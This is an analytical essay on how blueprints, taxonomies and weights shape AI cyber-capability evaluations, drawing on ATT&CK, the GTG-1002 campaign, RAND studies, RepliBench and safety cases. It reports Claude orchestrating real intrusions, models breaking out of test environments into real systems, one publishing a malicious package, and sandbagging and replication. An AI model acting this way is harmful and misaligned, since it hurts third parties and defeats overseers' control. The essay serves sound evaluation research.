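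Human operators chose the targets. Software built around Claude Code then split each attack into small jobs, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and used the results to set further jobs. The operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms carrying out defensive tests, and each job looked legitimate on its own. In one intrusion, Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the internal network, collected login keys there and used them to reach other systems.

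Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example from its report, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, then preparing and carrying out an attack, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. Most of the tools were open-source programs that penetration testers also use. The attackers' own code mainly connected those tools to Claude.

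*Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, a commentary by the research firm Forrester, suggested that Anthropic should ideally have mapped the GTG-1002 campaign to ATT&CK. When Guru and colleagues did so, they counted 30 techniques across 13 tactics. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had comparable profiles, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. An analyst who saw only the list of techniques would have had little reason to single out GTG-1002.

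Guru and colleagues think the difference was orchestration, meaning that the AI linked many steps into one operation and made decisions along the way. This is plausible, but the score of 100 doesn't prove it. A state-backed group that broke into government agencies would have earned many points for threat and impact even if people had made every decision. The AI was also less independent than "autonomous" suggests. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation and decided what data to take. They also had to check Claude's work, because it sometimes made up data or reported stolen passwords that didn't work. Forrester judged the attack not quite autonomous.

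GTG-1002's operation still required a wide range of techniques. It used nearly twice as many as the median account, and all but one of the tactics. If the model couldn't have collected passwords or explored a network, the operators would have had to do those jobs themselves. So breadth can be necessary for the most ambitious attacks and still be a poor way to predict which attackers will carry them out.

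### The decisions that ATT&CK leaves out

All 13,873 observations fitted somewhere in ATT&CK, but Guru and colleagues found no entry for an AI that runs a whole attack, decides in real time where to go next, or acts without human intervention. An analyst could file GTG-1002's use of stolen keys under one technique and its exploration of the network under another, but had nowhere to record that Claude had found the keys and worked out where to use them.

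This omission makes sense in a catalogue of what human attackers do. A person always decides what to do next, so MITRE could take those decisions for granted and list the actions that defenders might detect. When the attacker is a model, its ability to make those decisions is one of the main things an evaluator needs to assess.

Messick calls this construct underrepresentation, and here it comes from the taxonomy as well as the choice of tasks. An author whose test has only one Exfiltration task can write nine more. But if the taxonomy has no category for linking techniques together, nothing in it will prompt the author to test that skill, and the coverage figure won't show the gap.

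Suppose two models pass every task that tests a single technique, as long as the task supplies the necessary information. Both then attempt a 20-step attack in which they have to choose each next step themselves, and one wrong choice ends the attack. The first model chooses correctly 99% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Over the 19 choices between steps, the first has an 83% chance of reaching the end and the second a 14% chance. Adding more single-technique tasks to the test would not reveal this difference, because both models would pass all of them.

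Real attackers can recover from many mistakes, so the difference would usually be smaller. Evaluators don't have to wait for MITRE to add a category, because a test of a whole attack, such as AISI's ranges, requires the model to make these choices. But an evaluator who only worked through the catalogue might never decide to run such a test, because that decision comes from thinking about how attacks work.

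Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the existing ones. This would be more complicated than adding another tactic. A Discovery task can involve almost nothing except discovery, but an orchestration task has to include several other techniques for the model to link. Orchestration would also need more than one task, like any other category.

Anthropic said in June 2026 that it was discussing possible changes with MITRE. According to MITRE, the October version of ATT&CK added AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* lists direct and indirect prompt injection among the additions. These techniques trick an AI system with malicious instructions and don't involve an AI system running an attack.

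The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) has a project called Attack Flow, which MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts* describes as helping defenders turn evidence from an incident into flows of connected steps. A test designer could use such a flow to build a task with several dependent steps, but would still have to decide how much of the plan to give the model, because following a supplied plan doesn't show that the model can make one.

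### Limits of the account study

The study covers only Anthropic's users, and only those the company caught. An attacker who used Claude for phishing and a different model for lateral movement would look less capable in this data than they were. Anyone skilled enough to escape detection would be missing. Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps, because AI companies are almost the only organisations that can see how attackers use their models. Bengio and colleagues likewise cite security analyses by AI companies as evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks.

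Selecting accounts with detailed records could have distorted the correlation in either direction. Accounts with few techniques and no sign of serious danger would have given investigators little to record, so they were probably more likely to be left out. The remaining accounts would then tend to have either many techniques or another alarming feature, which would make breadth and risk look less related than they are. But investigators may also have studied dangerous accounts more closely and noticed more of their techniques, which would make the correlation too high.

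The risk score also reflects Anthropic's ideas about danger. Guru and colleagues write that they gave the highest risk weight per user to lateral movement, stealing stored passwords and web shells (programs that give an attacker control of a web server). If accounts received points for these techniques, users of lateral movement scored higher partly because Anthropic had chosen to weight it heavily. Even without such a rule, they would tend to receive more points for impact, since someone moving between machines has usually already broken into one.

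Claude's role in the grading probably matters less. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the new ranking of all 832 accounts correlated with the old one at 0.96. This suggests that Claude's judgments of skill had little effect on the rankings. But the two versions share most of their points, so they were bound to be similar, and comparing them can't show whether either measures danger well. To test that, Anthropic would need to compare the scores with the damage that accounts went on to do, which is difficult when it bans them.

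A more basic problem is that these results compare users, while a model evaluation compares models. All 832 users had access to Claude, so their risk scores differed largely because of what they wanted and how they used it, although the available models changed during the year. If few people used Claude for lateral movement, that would not show that it lacked the skill, since they may have preferred to do it themselves or Claude may have refused. The correlation of 0.27 is therefore good reason to doubt that the number of techniques people use is a good sign of how dangerous they are, but it is only indirect evidence about whether a model capable of more techniques is more dangerous.

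To test directly whether using more techniques makes an attacker more dangerous, researchers would need to count how many techniques each of several models can carry out, then have the same models attempt realistic attacks. A high correlation between technique count and attack success among models of similar general ability would support using breadth as a measure of danger.

### RAND's novices and agents

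Two studies by RAND, an American research organisation, come closer to an experiment because they used the same challenges with different kinds of AI help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants, half of whom could use AI models, attempted three multi-step attack chains.

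AI access made no statistically significant difference to most of the results. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with more technical experience. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the early questions, so AI seems to have helped them more with starting than with finishing. Refusals may have reduced AI's effect, since half the people with AI access had at least one query refused.

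RAND researchers later gave the challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Claude Code solved every challenge in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking and intervened mainly when a program stopped responding.

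The challenges had not changed, so a wider range of techniques doesn't explain the improvement. In the first study, a person had to understand the chatbot's advice, carry it out and decide what to ask next. In the second, the agent did nearly all of this. The result fits the idea that orchestration matters, but the later models were also more capable, which could explain some or all of the improvement. A clearer test would compare people using a model as a chatbot with people using the same model as an agent.

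The title's claim about novices is partly an inference, because the researchers ran the agents themselves. One model also had an easier task because it used progress that a different model had left on a target. Sperisen and colleagues warn that the target systems had no active defenders and call for tests that include them.

### Real break-ins during cyber tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models accidentally broke into the systems of real organisations. The models had reached the internet through a badly configured test environment, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September 2026.

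In the first three cases, the models used basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords or services that required no password. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 tried several ways to get past the obstacles to opening an account on a public software library, eventually opened one, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

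Counting advanced techniques would not have made this run look especially dangerous. The model's persistence after repeated failures mattered more, as did its willingness to continue despite signs that the systems were real. A test of ability wouldn't measure that willingness. The case also gives some support to the coverage view, because opening accounts for an attack belongs to Resource Development, the tactic for which 3CB has no challenge.

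Research published around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 similarly suggests that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous, but that defenders were still facing methods they already knew (THE Journal, *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks*, 2026).

Four incidents are far too few to estimate how breadth relates to harm, and Anthropic's targets happened to be weakly protected. OpenAI's models needed a more advanced technique in an incident the company disclosed on 21 July. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape from an isolated test environment, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Testing whether the models could find and exploit unknown flaws would have given a useful warning, even with no tasks in any other category.

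## How the choice of categories and weights changes the result

A release committee usually wants a single score, so someone has to decide how much finding unknown flaws should count compared with, for example, moving through a network. Writing a test's blueprint involves several decisions like this, and each one can change the conclusion about how dangerous the same model is.

Suppose our imaginary test has one task for each of the 14 tactics in version 15.1 of ATT&CK, and a new model passes all but the tasks for Privilege Escalation, Lateral Movement, Exfiltration and Impact. It scores 71% (10 of 14), so a company that requires extra safeguards for models that pass at least 12 tasks (86%) would release it without them. The company might have decided differently if it had chosen another taxonomy, divided the same taxonomy into finer categories, assigned some tasks to different categories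 or weighted the categories unequally.

### Sorting the same results by another taxonomy

According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies often use ATT&CK, the Cyber Kill Chain or STRIDE in their threat models. STRIDE sorts threats by type, such as tampering with data.

Suppose the company had used the Kill Chain, which has seven stages. One plausible way to sort the 14 tasks puts a single task in each of five stages: Reconnaissance, Weaponization, Delivery, Exploitation, and Command and Control. Installation gets Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Defense Evasion. Actions on Objectives gets the other six tactics, from Credential Access to Impact. The model passes all five of the single tasks, two of the three in Installation and three of the six in Actions on Objectives. If the stages count equally, the score is

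(5 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 7 ≈ 0.88.

The model is now above the 86% threshold. Three of its four failures are in Actions on Objectives, and together they lower its score by only half of one stage's credit. MITRE began ATT&CK to help defenders find intruders inside a network, so it divides what intruders do there much more finely than the Cyber Kill Chain does. Neither taxonomy was designed to determine how much each part of an attack should count in a safety test.

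The choice of taxonomy also limits what a test can include. According to MITRE's *Contribute* page, ATT&CK accepts only behaviour seen in real attacks and excludes hypothetical techniques, laboratory demonstrations and methods that only authorised testers have used. This rule is sensible for defenders because it saves them from preparing for attacks that nobody carries out. But one of the two conditions in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is that a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack, and a blueprint copied from ATT&CK has no category for that.

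### Splitting Defense Evasion

MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment on 28 April 2026, the main change to ATT&CK's tactics since version 15. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* points out that attackers did not change their behavior that day.

A test score could still have changed. Suppose the threshold is 80% and another model passes 11 of 14 tasks (79%), including the one for Defense Evasion. After the split, the evaluator replaces that task with one task for each of the two new tactics. If the model passes both, it scores 12 out of 15 and reaches the 80% threshold exactly. If it passes only one, its score falls to 73%. The split also raises the share of the total score for evading defences from 7% to 13%, although nobody decided that it had become more important.

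Changes to techniques within a tactic matter too. MITRE merged the technique Impair Defenses and two of its sub-techniques into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools. More than half of the accounts in Anthropic's study of misuse had used AI for Impair Defenses, so an evaluator who bases weights on that study has to reclassify those observations. Resource Development now includes the technique Generate Content, which covers writing phishing messages, so an evaluator could file a task about writing a phishing email under either Resource Development or Initial Access.

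### 3CB's signing task

The 3CB paper states that the benchmark fully covers ATT&CK, with at least one technique for each of the 14 tactics. Whether this is true depends on which tactic the task "sign" belongs to. In this task, the model creates a signing key, signs a program with it and submits the program to a checker, which prints the flag if the signature is valid.

The October 2024 text of the *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* paper puts the task "sign" in two different categories. The table of tasks lists it under Defense Evasion and lists nothing under Resource Development. But the results give it the identifier T1587, which in ATT&CK is Develop Capabilities, a part of Resource Development that includes creating self-signed certificates for code, according to MITRE's *Resource Development* page. Anurin and colleagues revised the paper that November and may have changed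 these labels. A later adaptation of 3CB for Inspect, the UK government's testing software, calls the task "resourcedevelopment_signing".

3CB covers all 14 tactics if the task of creating a key and signing a program counts as Resource Development, because another task covers Defense Evasion, but only 13 if it counts as Defense Evasion. Both choices are reasonable. Creating a key is preparation for an attack, but the purpose of signing a program is to get it past a check, and MITRE mentions that stolen signing certificates can help with Defense Evasion.

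The current version of ATT&CK makes the question harder. The other Defense Evasion task, about a program that behaves differently when someone inspects it, fits Stealth. The signing task could fit Stealth, Defense Impairment or Resource Development. 3CB covers 13 of the 15 tactics if the signing task counts as Stealth, 14 if it counts as one of the other two, and all 15 if it can count as both of them.

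Coverage is limited even under the most generous classification of tasks. Develop Capabilities was the most common technique in Anthropic's study, mostly because so many accounts had used AI to write malware. 3CB's signing task can be counted under that technique, but a model can pass it without writing any malware.

How tasks are categorized can also change the conclusion about a single category. 3CB's table lists "binpwn", in which the model extracts a secret from a program that asks for a password, under Privilege Escalation. The results label the same task T1552, ATT&CK's identifier for Unsecured Credentials, which is a Credential Access technique. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very reliable on binpwn but never solved the only task that the table lists under Credential Access, which is to find a password in a long command log. The model therefore failed Credential Access completely under the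 table's categories but passed one of two tasks under the identifiers in the results.

The public version of 3CB has yet another blueprint. Anurin and colleagues withheld four tasks, each the only one listed for its tactic (Execution, Credential Access, Lateral Movement, and Command and Control). By the labels in the paper's table, the 11 public tasks cover nine of the 14 tactics. The Inspect adaptation also has 11 tasks, but it lacks the paper's Persistence and Exfiltration tasks and includes two that the table doesn't list, one of which is to calculate a factorial in Python. GPT-4o scored 82% on this version, compared with 73% in the paper. The adaptation's documentation attributes such differences to the prompts and command formats, but the tasks differ as well. With a standard error of 12 percentage points, the gap could also be chance.

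### Weights based on misuse, cost and severity

Using equal weights means assuming that all tactics matter equally and that MITRE's divisions are the right units of measurement.

An evaluator could instead weight each tactic by how often real attackers use AI for it. The four tactics that our model failed make up 8.7% of the observations that Guru and colleagues collected from accounts that Anthropic banned. Lateral Movement accounts for only 0.7%, Privilege Escalation for 2.4%, and Exfiltration and Impact for 2.8% each. With these weights, the model's score rises from 71% to 91%.

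Weights could also be based on Google DeepMind's estimates of what human attackers spend on each Kill Chain stage, in which case Weaponization would count most. A third option is to give extra weight to the tactics that do the most harm. If an evaluator judged the four failed tactics to be three times as important as the others, the score would be 10/22, or 45%.

| Rule for combining the same 14 results | Score | Extra safeguards at 86%? |
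|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each ATT&CK tactic | 71% | No |
| Equal weight for each Kill Chain stage | 88% | Yes |
| ATT&CK tactics weighted by observed misuse | 91% | Yes |
| Kill Chain stages weighted by human cost | 90% | Yes |
| Four failed tactics weighted three times as heavily | 45% | No |

Weighting by misuse assumes that attackers will use the next model as they used earlier ones, which is doubtful. People may have rarely asked Claude for help with lateral movement because it refused or wasn't good at it. If so, the weights will be lowest for skills that earlier models lacked, and a new model that acquires one of them will gain almost no points for it. Tactics with many techniques also have more chances to appear in the data, so part of Defense Evasion's large share may come from how MITRE divided the catalogue.

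Weighting by cost assumes that a step is more dangerous to automate if it takes people more time and money. This makes sense for judging how much a model helps human attackers, though DeepMind's estimates are rough.

Severity weights best fit the purpose of a safety test, but they are the hardest to justify. An evaluator could try to derive them from Anthropic's risk scores, but weights proportional to those scores would make Lateral Movement count only about a fifth more than an average tactic. Even if the other three failed tactics got the same increase, our model's score would fall only from 71% to 68%. Larger weights need other evidence, such as the damage caused by past attacks, but the damage from a single ransomware attack is hard to divide among the steps that led to it.

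Weights can also reverse the order of two models. A second model might pass only the four tactics that the first one fails. With equal weights, the first model leads by 71% to 29%. With triple weights for those four tactics, the second leads by 55% to 45%. The order changes once each of the four tactics has more than 2.5 times the weight of each of the others. If attackers can already get into networks easily, the second model might well be more dangerous.

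All of these rules add up the category scores. Adding is reasonable if a skilled person is working with the model and can do the steps it fails. If the model has to carry out an attack alone, it may be better to multiply its success rates on the necessary steps.

The weight given to each difficulty level also changes the score. In the DeepMind test, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash solved both of the simplest challenges, four of eight easy ones, four of 28 medium ones and one of 12 hard ones. It solved 11 of 50 overall, or 22%. If the four levels counted equally, the score would be 43%. The overall score is lower mostly because 40 of the 50 challenges chosen were medium or hard.

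### Comparing benchmarks with the EU's list

People can also use a taxonomy to check existing tests. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with a list in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. The list has 13 capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills and evading human oversight, and nine propensities (tendencies such as discriminatory bias).

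Prandi and colleagues had experts label 597 questions. They had three language models label the same questions and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed best with the experts, to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's questions concerned hallucination, the tendency to present false information as fact, and 31.2% concerned a lack of reliability. These percentages can overlap because one question can have several labels. Only 31 questions in the whole collection tested offensive cyber skills, and 17 tested knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. No question tested evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or the ability to do AI research.

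The zeros are believable for these six benchmarks, which are mostly exams and puzzles. There is no reason to expect an exam like MMLU to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. But the zeros are little evidence about dangerous capability evaluations in general, because none of the six was designed to test for dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues left out SecureBio, a specialised test that their own survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. They acknowledge that companies also use specialist outside evaluators, but argue that such confidential tests don't provide the standardised public evidence that regulation needs. That is a fair point about public accountability, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for these capabilities.

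The labels are less reliable than they appear from the kappa values. Questions on offensive cyber skills are so rare that the 597 hand-labelled ones probably included none, so the check barely tested how well Gemini recognised them. Most of the questions behind the large figure for hallucination come from MMLU. Prandi and colleagues explain that the method treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, but a model that doesn't know a historical date isn't necessarily inclined to make things up.

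Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and exactly the same number as tests of hallucination. This looks like a labelling error. Gemini may have attached the same group of labels to most of the exam. Prandi and colleagues instead interpret the figure as a sign that harmful use is a high priority in the exam.

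Prandi and colleagues weight the six benchmarks equally by averaging their percentages, which raises this category's share from less than 1% of all the questions to 12.35%. There is a good reason to do this, since it prevents MMLU's 115,700 questions from dominating the result. But it also gives one question in Humanity's Last Exam as much influence as 46 in MMLU, so a mistake in labelling the smaller benchmark has a large effect.

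Deciding what counts towards each risk has an even larger effect on the study's figures for broad risks. Prandi and colleagues found 88.2% coverage for harmful manipulation, compared with 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. The code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so they made the assignments themselves and put hallucination and bias under manipulation. Without those two, coverage of manipulation falls to 5.6%. Most of the remaining coverage comes from questions about processing several kinds of media, and Prandi and colleagues admit that the vast majority of these only describe pictures in words. Removing all the media questions too lowers coverage to 0.7%, slightly below the figure for cyber offence.

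One proposal is to build a new benchmark with balanced coverage of the EU's whole list. If "balanced" means equal weights for the 22 entries, each would count for about 4.5% of the result. Offensive cyber skills would count as one entry, while autonomy, self-reasoning, evading oversight, self-replication and AI research would count as five. Some evaluators would welcome this emphasis on losing control of AI, but it would result from how finely the list divides that subject.

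### What biological tests leave out

In biology, a good test question about a weapon could itself help someone make one. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, recommends minimising this risk while measuring skills that could help an attacker cause serious harm. It also recommends that test designers match tasks to steps on a pathway to harm and consider both past attempts at bioterrorism and what new technology may make possible.

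The initial version of the Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework, by Ackerman and colleagues, divides bacterial threats into broad categories, the categories into elements, and the elements into tasks that an attacker would have to complete. The designers then write questions for each task, which makes it possible to trace a question to the task it is supposed to test and to notice a task that has no questions. The framework covers practical parts of an attack as well as laboratory science, so it doesn't reduce biological danger to textbook knowledge.

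*BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), which proposes a different way to classify biological misuse, praises the framework's more realistic threat scenarios but criticises it for focusing on tasks without an explicit scale for how serious misuse becomes or a view of the whole process. Without such a scale, a benchmark's total could weight a question about a minor step the same as one about a decisive step, even if the taxonomy had more levels.

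In 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark, which uses multiple-choice questions as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed sensitive material before publication, so the public questions mostly cover knowledge close to the most hazardous content. This was a responsible choice, but it leaves the most important part of the domain out of the test.

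Questions about neighbouring material can substitute for questions about hazardous material if models that do well on the first usually do well on the second. That may be true of models trained on similar data. It could fail for a model whose developer removed only the most dangerous documents from the training data, since the model could still score well on the public questions. Public scores alone aren't enough to check this. An evaluator with secure facilities could give several models both the public questions and a private set covering the omitted content, then publish only how closely the two sets of scores match.

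The blueprint should also list what it omits. If the designers delete the hazardous categories, the remaining questions can appear to cover the whole subject. Keeping those categories and marking them "tested privately" or "not tested" lets readers see the gap without learning anything dangerous.

### Finding out how much the blueprint matters

A company can't build a test without making these judgements, but it can let other people see and challenge them. The easiest step is to publish the categories, the weights and the result for each task, so that anyone who disagrees with the weights can recalculate the score. The company should choose the weights before it sees the results, because otherwise it could try several defensible sets and report the one that allows an early release. The Frontier Model Forum already advises companies to state the main assumptions in their threat models, and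 companies could include the weights there.

The company can then do a sensitivity analysis, changing the assumptions to see whether the decision changes. Our first model fails privilege escalation, lateral movement, exfiltration and impact. It reaches the threshold of 12/14 if these four tactics together have no more than 2/14, or about 14%, of the total weight. They have 29% under equal weights and 8.7% under weights based on the misuse data. The committee can therefore discuss whether these four tactics together deserve more than 14% of the score.

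A computer can also try many sets of weights. If every possible set of 14 weights is equally likely, about 10% put this model at or above the threshold. That figure isn't the probability that the model is dangerous, because many of the sets are absurd and the misuse weights, which someone might seriously propose, are in the minority. But if no reasonable set changed the decision, the committee could stop arguing about weights.

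A sensitivity analysis that only changes weights keeps the same tasks, so it can't show what the blueprint left out. A second team could check for this by writing its own blueprint and tasks without seeing the first team's. Cronbach proposed a similar experiment for educational tests in 1971, with two teams working from the same description of the subject. For a cyber test, one team might start from ATT&CK and the other from the most expensive steps in recent attacks. If both tests led to the same decisions about several models, the choice of blueprint would probably matter little for models like those. If the decisions differed, the evaluators could examine the tasks responsible. Using two teams would roughly double the cost of writing the test, so it makes most sense for the highest-stakes decisions.

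Independent reviewers could sort the tasks into categories without seeing the author's labels, as in the exercise that Sireci and Faulkner-Bond describe, and set a range for each weight before anyone tests the model. The reviewers should include people who investigate real attacks as well as people who write tests, because the two groups are likely to notice different omissions. Reviewers with security clearance could also check whether private tasks cover what the public version omits. But if all the reviewers learned the subject from ATT&CK, they may agree with one another and still miss the same things.

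For some decisions, the company can avoid weights by setting a separate threshold for each serious danger. A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems might need extra safeguards whatever its score on phishing. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold works this way. The company still has to decide which dangers get their own threshold and what evidence would show that a model has reached one.

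## What passing or failing every category proves

One success can show that a model has reached a danger threshold, but failures can show that it is below the threshold only if several assumptions hold. Suppose a model steals a file from a simulated company network, and evaluators confirm from the log that it used the intended means. The model has the skill, at least on that network and with those tools, whatever its results on the other 13 tasks. But it might succeed only once in fifty attempts, or fail against a better defended network, so one success doesn't establish how a real attack would go.

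A model that fails may lack the skill. It may also have refused, needed better supporting software, detected the test and deliberately underperformed, or been able to steal the file with a different technique. Anyone who claims that the model can't steal data needs evidence against each of these other explanations.

### How much fourteen failures rule out

Fourteen failures leave room for a lot of undetected ability, even if the model tries its best. Suppose a tester draws 14 techniques at random from the 202 in version 15.1 of ATT&CK and builds a perfect test of each, and the model fails them all. If the model can do a share *p* of the techniques, the chance of 14 failures is about

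(1 − *p*)¹⁴.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.19. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the model can do at most about 19% of the techniques, or nearly 40 of them. If the model failed 56 random techniques, the upper bound would fall to about 5%, or around ten techniques. If the danger comes from a single technique, the tester would have to try 192 of the 202 to have a 95% chance of including it.

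A model that passes tests of 14 randomly chosen techniques might still be unable to do 19% of the catalogue, the same margin of uncertainty as when it fails all 14. This uncertainty matters less for safety, because one example is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, while showing that it can do nothing dangerous means ruling out every technique.

The 19% figure doesn't apply to tasks that experts choose and write. The calculation requires every technique to be equally likely to be selected, and 3CB, for instance, favours techniques that suit a text terminal. If experts pick unusually hard tasks, a model could fail all of them and still be able to perform well over 19% of the techniques in the catalogue. If they pick easy ones, 14 failures are stronger evidence of inability, but how much stronger depends on the experts' judgement of what is easy for a model.

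If a tester drew one technique at random from each of the 14 tactics, the 19% bound would apply to the average share of a tactic's techniques that the model can perform. It wouldn't apply to the share of all techniques, because one large tactic could contain most of the techniques the model can perform.

### Averages, chains and alternative routes

The implications of a set of passes and failures for an attack depend on how the categories combine. Averaging the results lets strength in one category make up for weakness in another, which is the problem Messick raised about total scores. If the categories are steps in a chain, the attack succeeds only if every step does, whereas if they are alternative routes, it needs only one to succeed.

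If a model succeeds 90% of the time at each of 14 independent steps, it completes the whole chain with probability 0.9¹⁴, or 23%. If it has a 5% chance on each of 14 independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%.

| Success rate in the 14 categories | Average | Chain | Alternative routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in each | 90% | 23% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% in each | 5% | Nearly 0% | 51% |
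| 100% in 13, 0% in one | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| 0% in 13, 100% in one | 7% | 0% | 100% |

A model that averages 93% across the categories may still be unable to complete an attack if it lacks a skill the attack requires, and a model that averages 7% may be able to complete one that requires only the skills it has.

Real steps are rarely independent. If the same missing skill blocks all 14 routes whenever it blocks one, the chance of success stays at 5% instead of rising to 51%. A model that can also retry, with three independent tries at each 90% step, completes the chain 99% of the time, provided that a failed try does no damage.

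An autonomous break-in is mostly a chain of steps, because a model has to get into the network before it can take anything out. An intrusion need not use all 14 tactics, though, and most steps can be done in more than one way. For example, an attacker can get in with a stolen password, a phishing email or a flaw in a server. Suppose an attack has four steps and the model has a 40% chance of success with any one method. It completes the attack 3% of the time if it can try only one method per step, but 38% of the time if it can try three independent methods. A test with one task per step would miss this difference.

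OpenAI's "Critical" threshold treats its two conditions as alternative routes, so an average of the two abilities would be the wrong summary.

Averaging scores across categories makes more sense when a skilled person can do the steps that the model fails. For example, a biological attack requires acquiring, producing and spreading an agent, and a person can supply a missing step. Failure at one step is therefore much stronger evidence of safety for a model acting alone than for a model helping a capable team.

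### What RepliBench infers from its parts

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* uses this kind of reasoning to study autonomous replication, an AI system's ability to make copies of itself that can replicate across the internet. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It concluded that a model would need four capabilities: obtaining its own weights, installing itself on other computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping its access while avoiding human control. The institute divided these four capabilities into 20 families of tasks, with 65 tasks in all (a caption in the same post gives 86).

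The AI Security Institute's replication test doesn't include a complete replication. The institute infers that a model which can't do all the tasks probably can't replicate, assuming it has broken replication down into the right tasks. It doesn't infer that a model which can do all of them could replicate, because the model would still have to put them together.

A failure in RepliBench is more informative than a failure in an ATT&CK category because the institute chose four capabilities that a replicating model needs, whereas MITRE chose tactics that attackers sometimes use. A model that fails the Impact task, for example, can still steal data without destroying anything.

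It is less safe to assume that individual tasks are necessary. None of the seven models the institute tested fooled a simple identity check with a fabricated photograph and matching identity card. The institute took this as a significant barrier to using ordinary financial services "without human enablers". But a human accomplice could pass the check, and a model that could steal computing power might not need a bank account. The institute also expected newer image generators to improve the results substantially.

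The best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached this level in nine families. A model with a 7% chance per attempt would have about a 50% chance over ten, so these results don't show that the best model could do the tasks reliably. A model trying to replicate may get only one attempt at some steps, such as copying its weights past a security team.

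Researchers who study loss of control more generally are also unsure how the parts combine. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including replication and strategic deception. They rated the evidence on replication "speculative" because the two studies they found had conflicting results. They declined to combine the eight properties into one estimate. The threat models they reviewed treat the properties as necessary for losing control, but nobody knows whether all eight together would be sufficient, and no validated model describes how they combine.

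### An inability safety case

The institute sees RepliBench as evidence for an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the inability version as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks.

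The developer starts from the claim that releasing the AI model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, then divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, it writes risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the AI model helps a technically minded non-expert find or exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.

Next, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are practical to run and should predict success at the real task. Goemans and colleagues suggest one set of capture-the-flag challenges for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. The pass mark is based on human performance, which gives it a justification that "12 out of 14" lacks. Evaluators estimate, ideally by experiment, how well non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices do on the tasks with only an internet search. If a non-expert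 with the model still performs below the apprentice level, the developer concludes that the model doesn't provide the feared help.

Finally, the developer runs the evaluation and argues that the score reflects the model's full ability.

This argument requires two kinds of coverage. The list of risk models has to include the dangerous ones, and the proxy tasks have to represent the ability each risk model describes. ATT&CK only partly helps with the first, because it lists methods but not combinations of method, attacker and target. A test could have a task for every tactic and still include no target that resembles a power station.

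Goemans and colleagues want developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, but not necessarily every possible attack. They reason that a model that fails these tests is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This saves a lot of testing if what is easy for people is also easy for models. The 3CB password challenge is a counterexample, because it was far harder for models than its creators expected. Developers therefore need data from earlier models to show that failing the easy tasks predicts failing the hard ones.

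No list of existing attacks can cover novel ones, so the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model if a new attack appears. Goemans and colleagues name several "defeaters", or reasons the argument could fail. A new kind of attack might do damage before anyone notices. A company has strong incentives not to withdraw a profitable product, and it can't withdraw an open-weight model, because other people have copies. Governments may keep some attack methods secret, which would leave gaps in the list of risk models. Evaluators under commercial pressure could choose tasks that the model does badly on.

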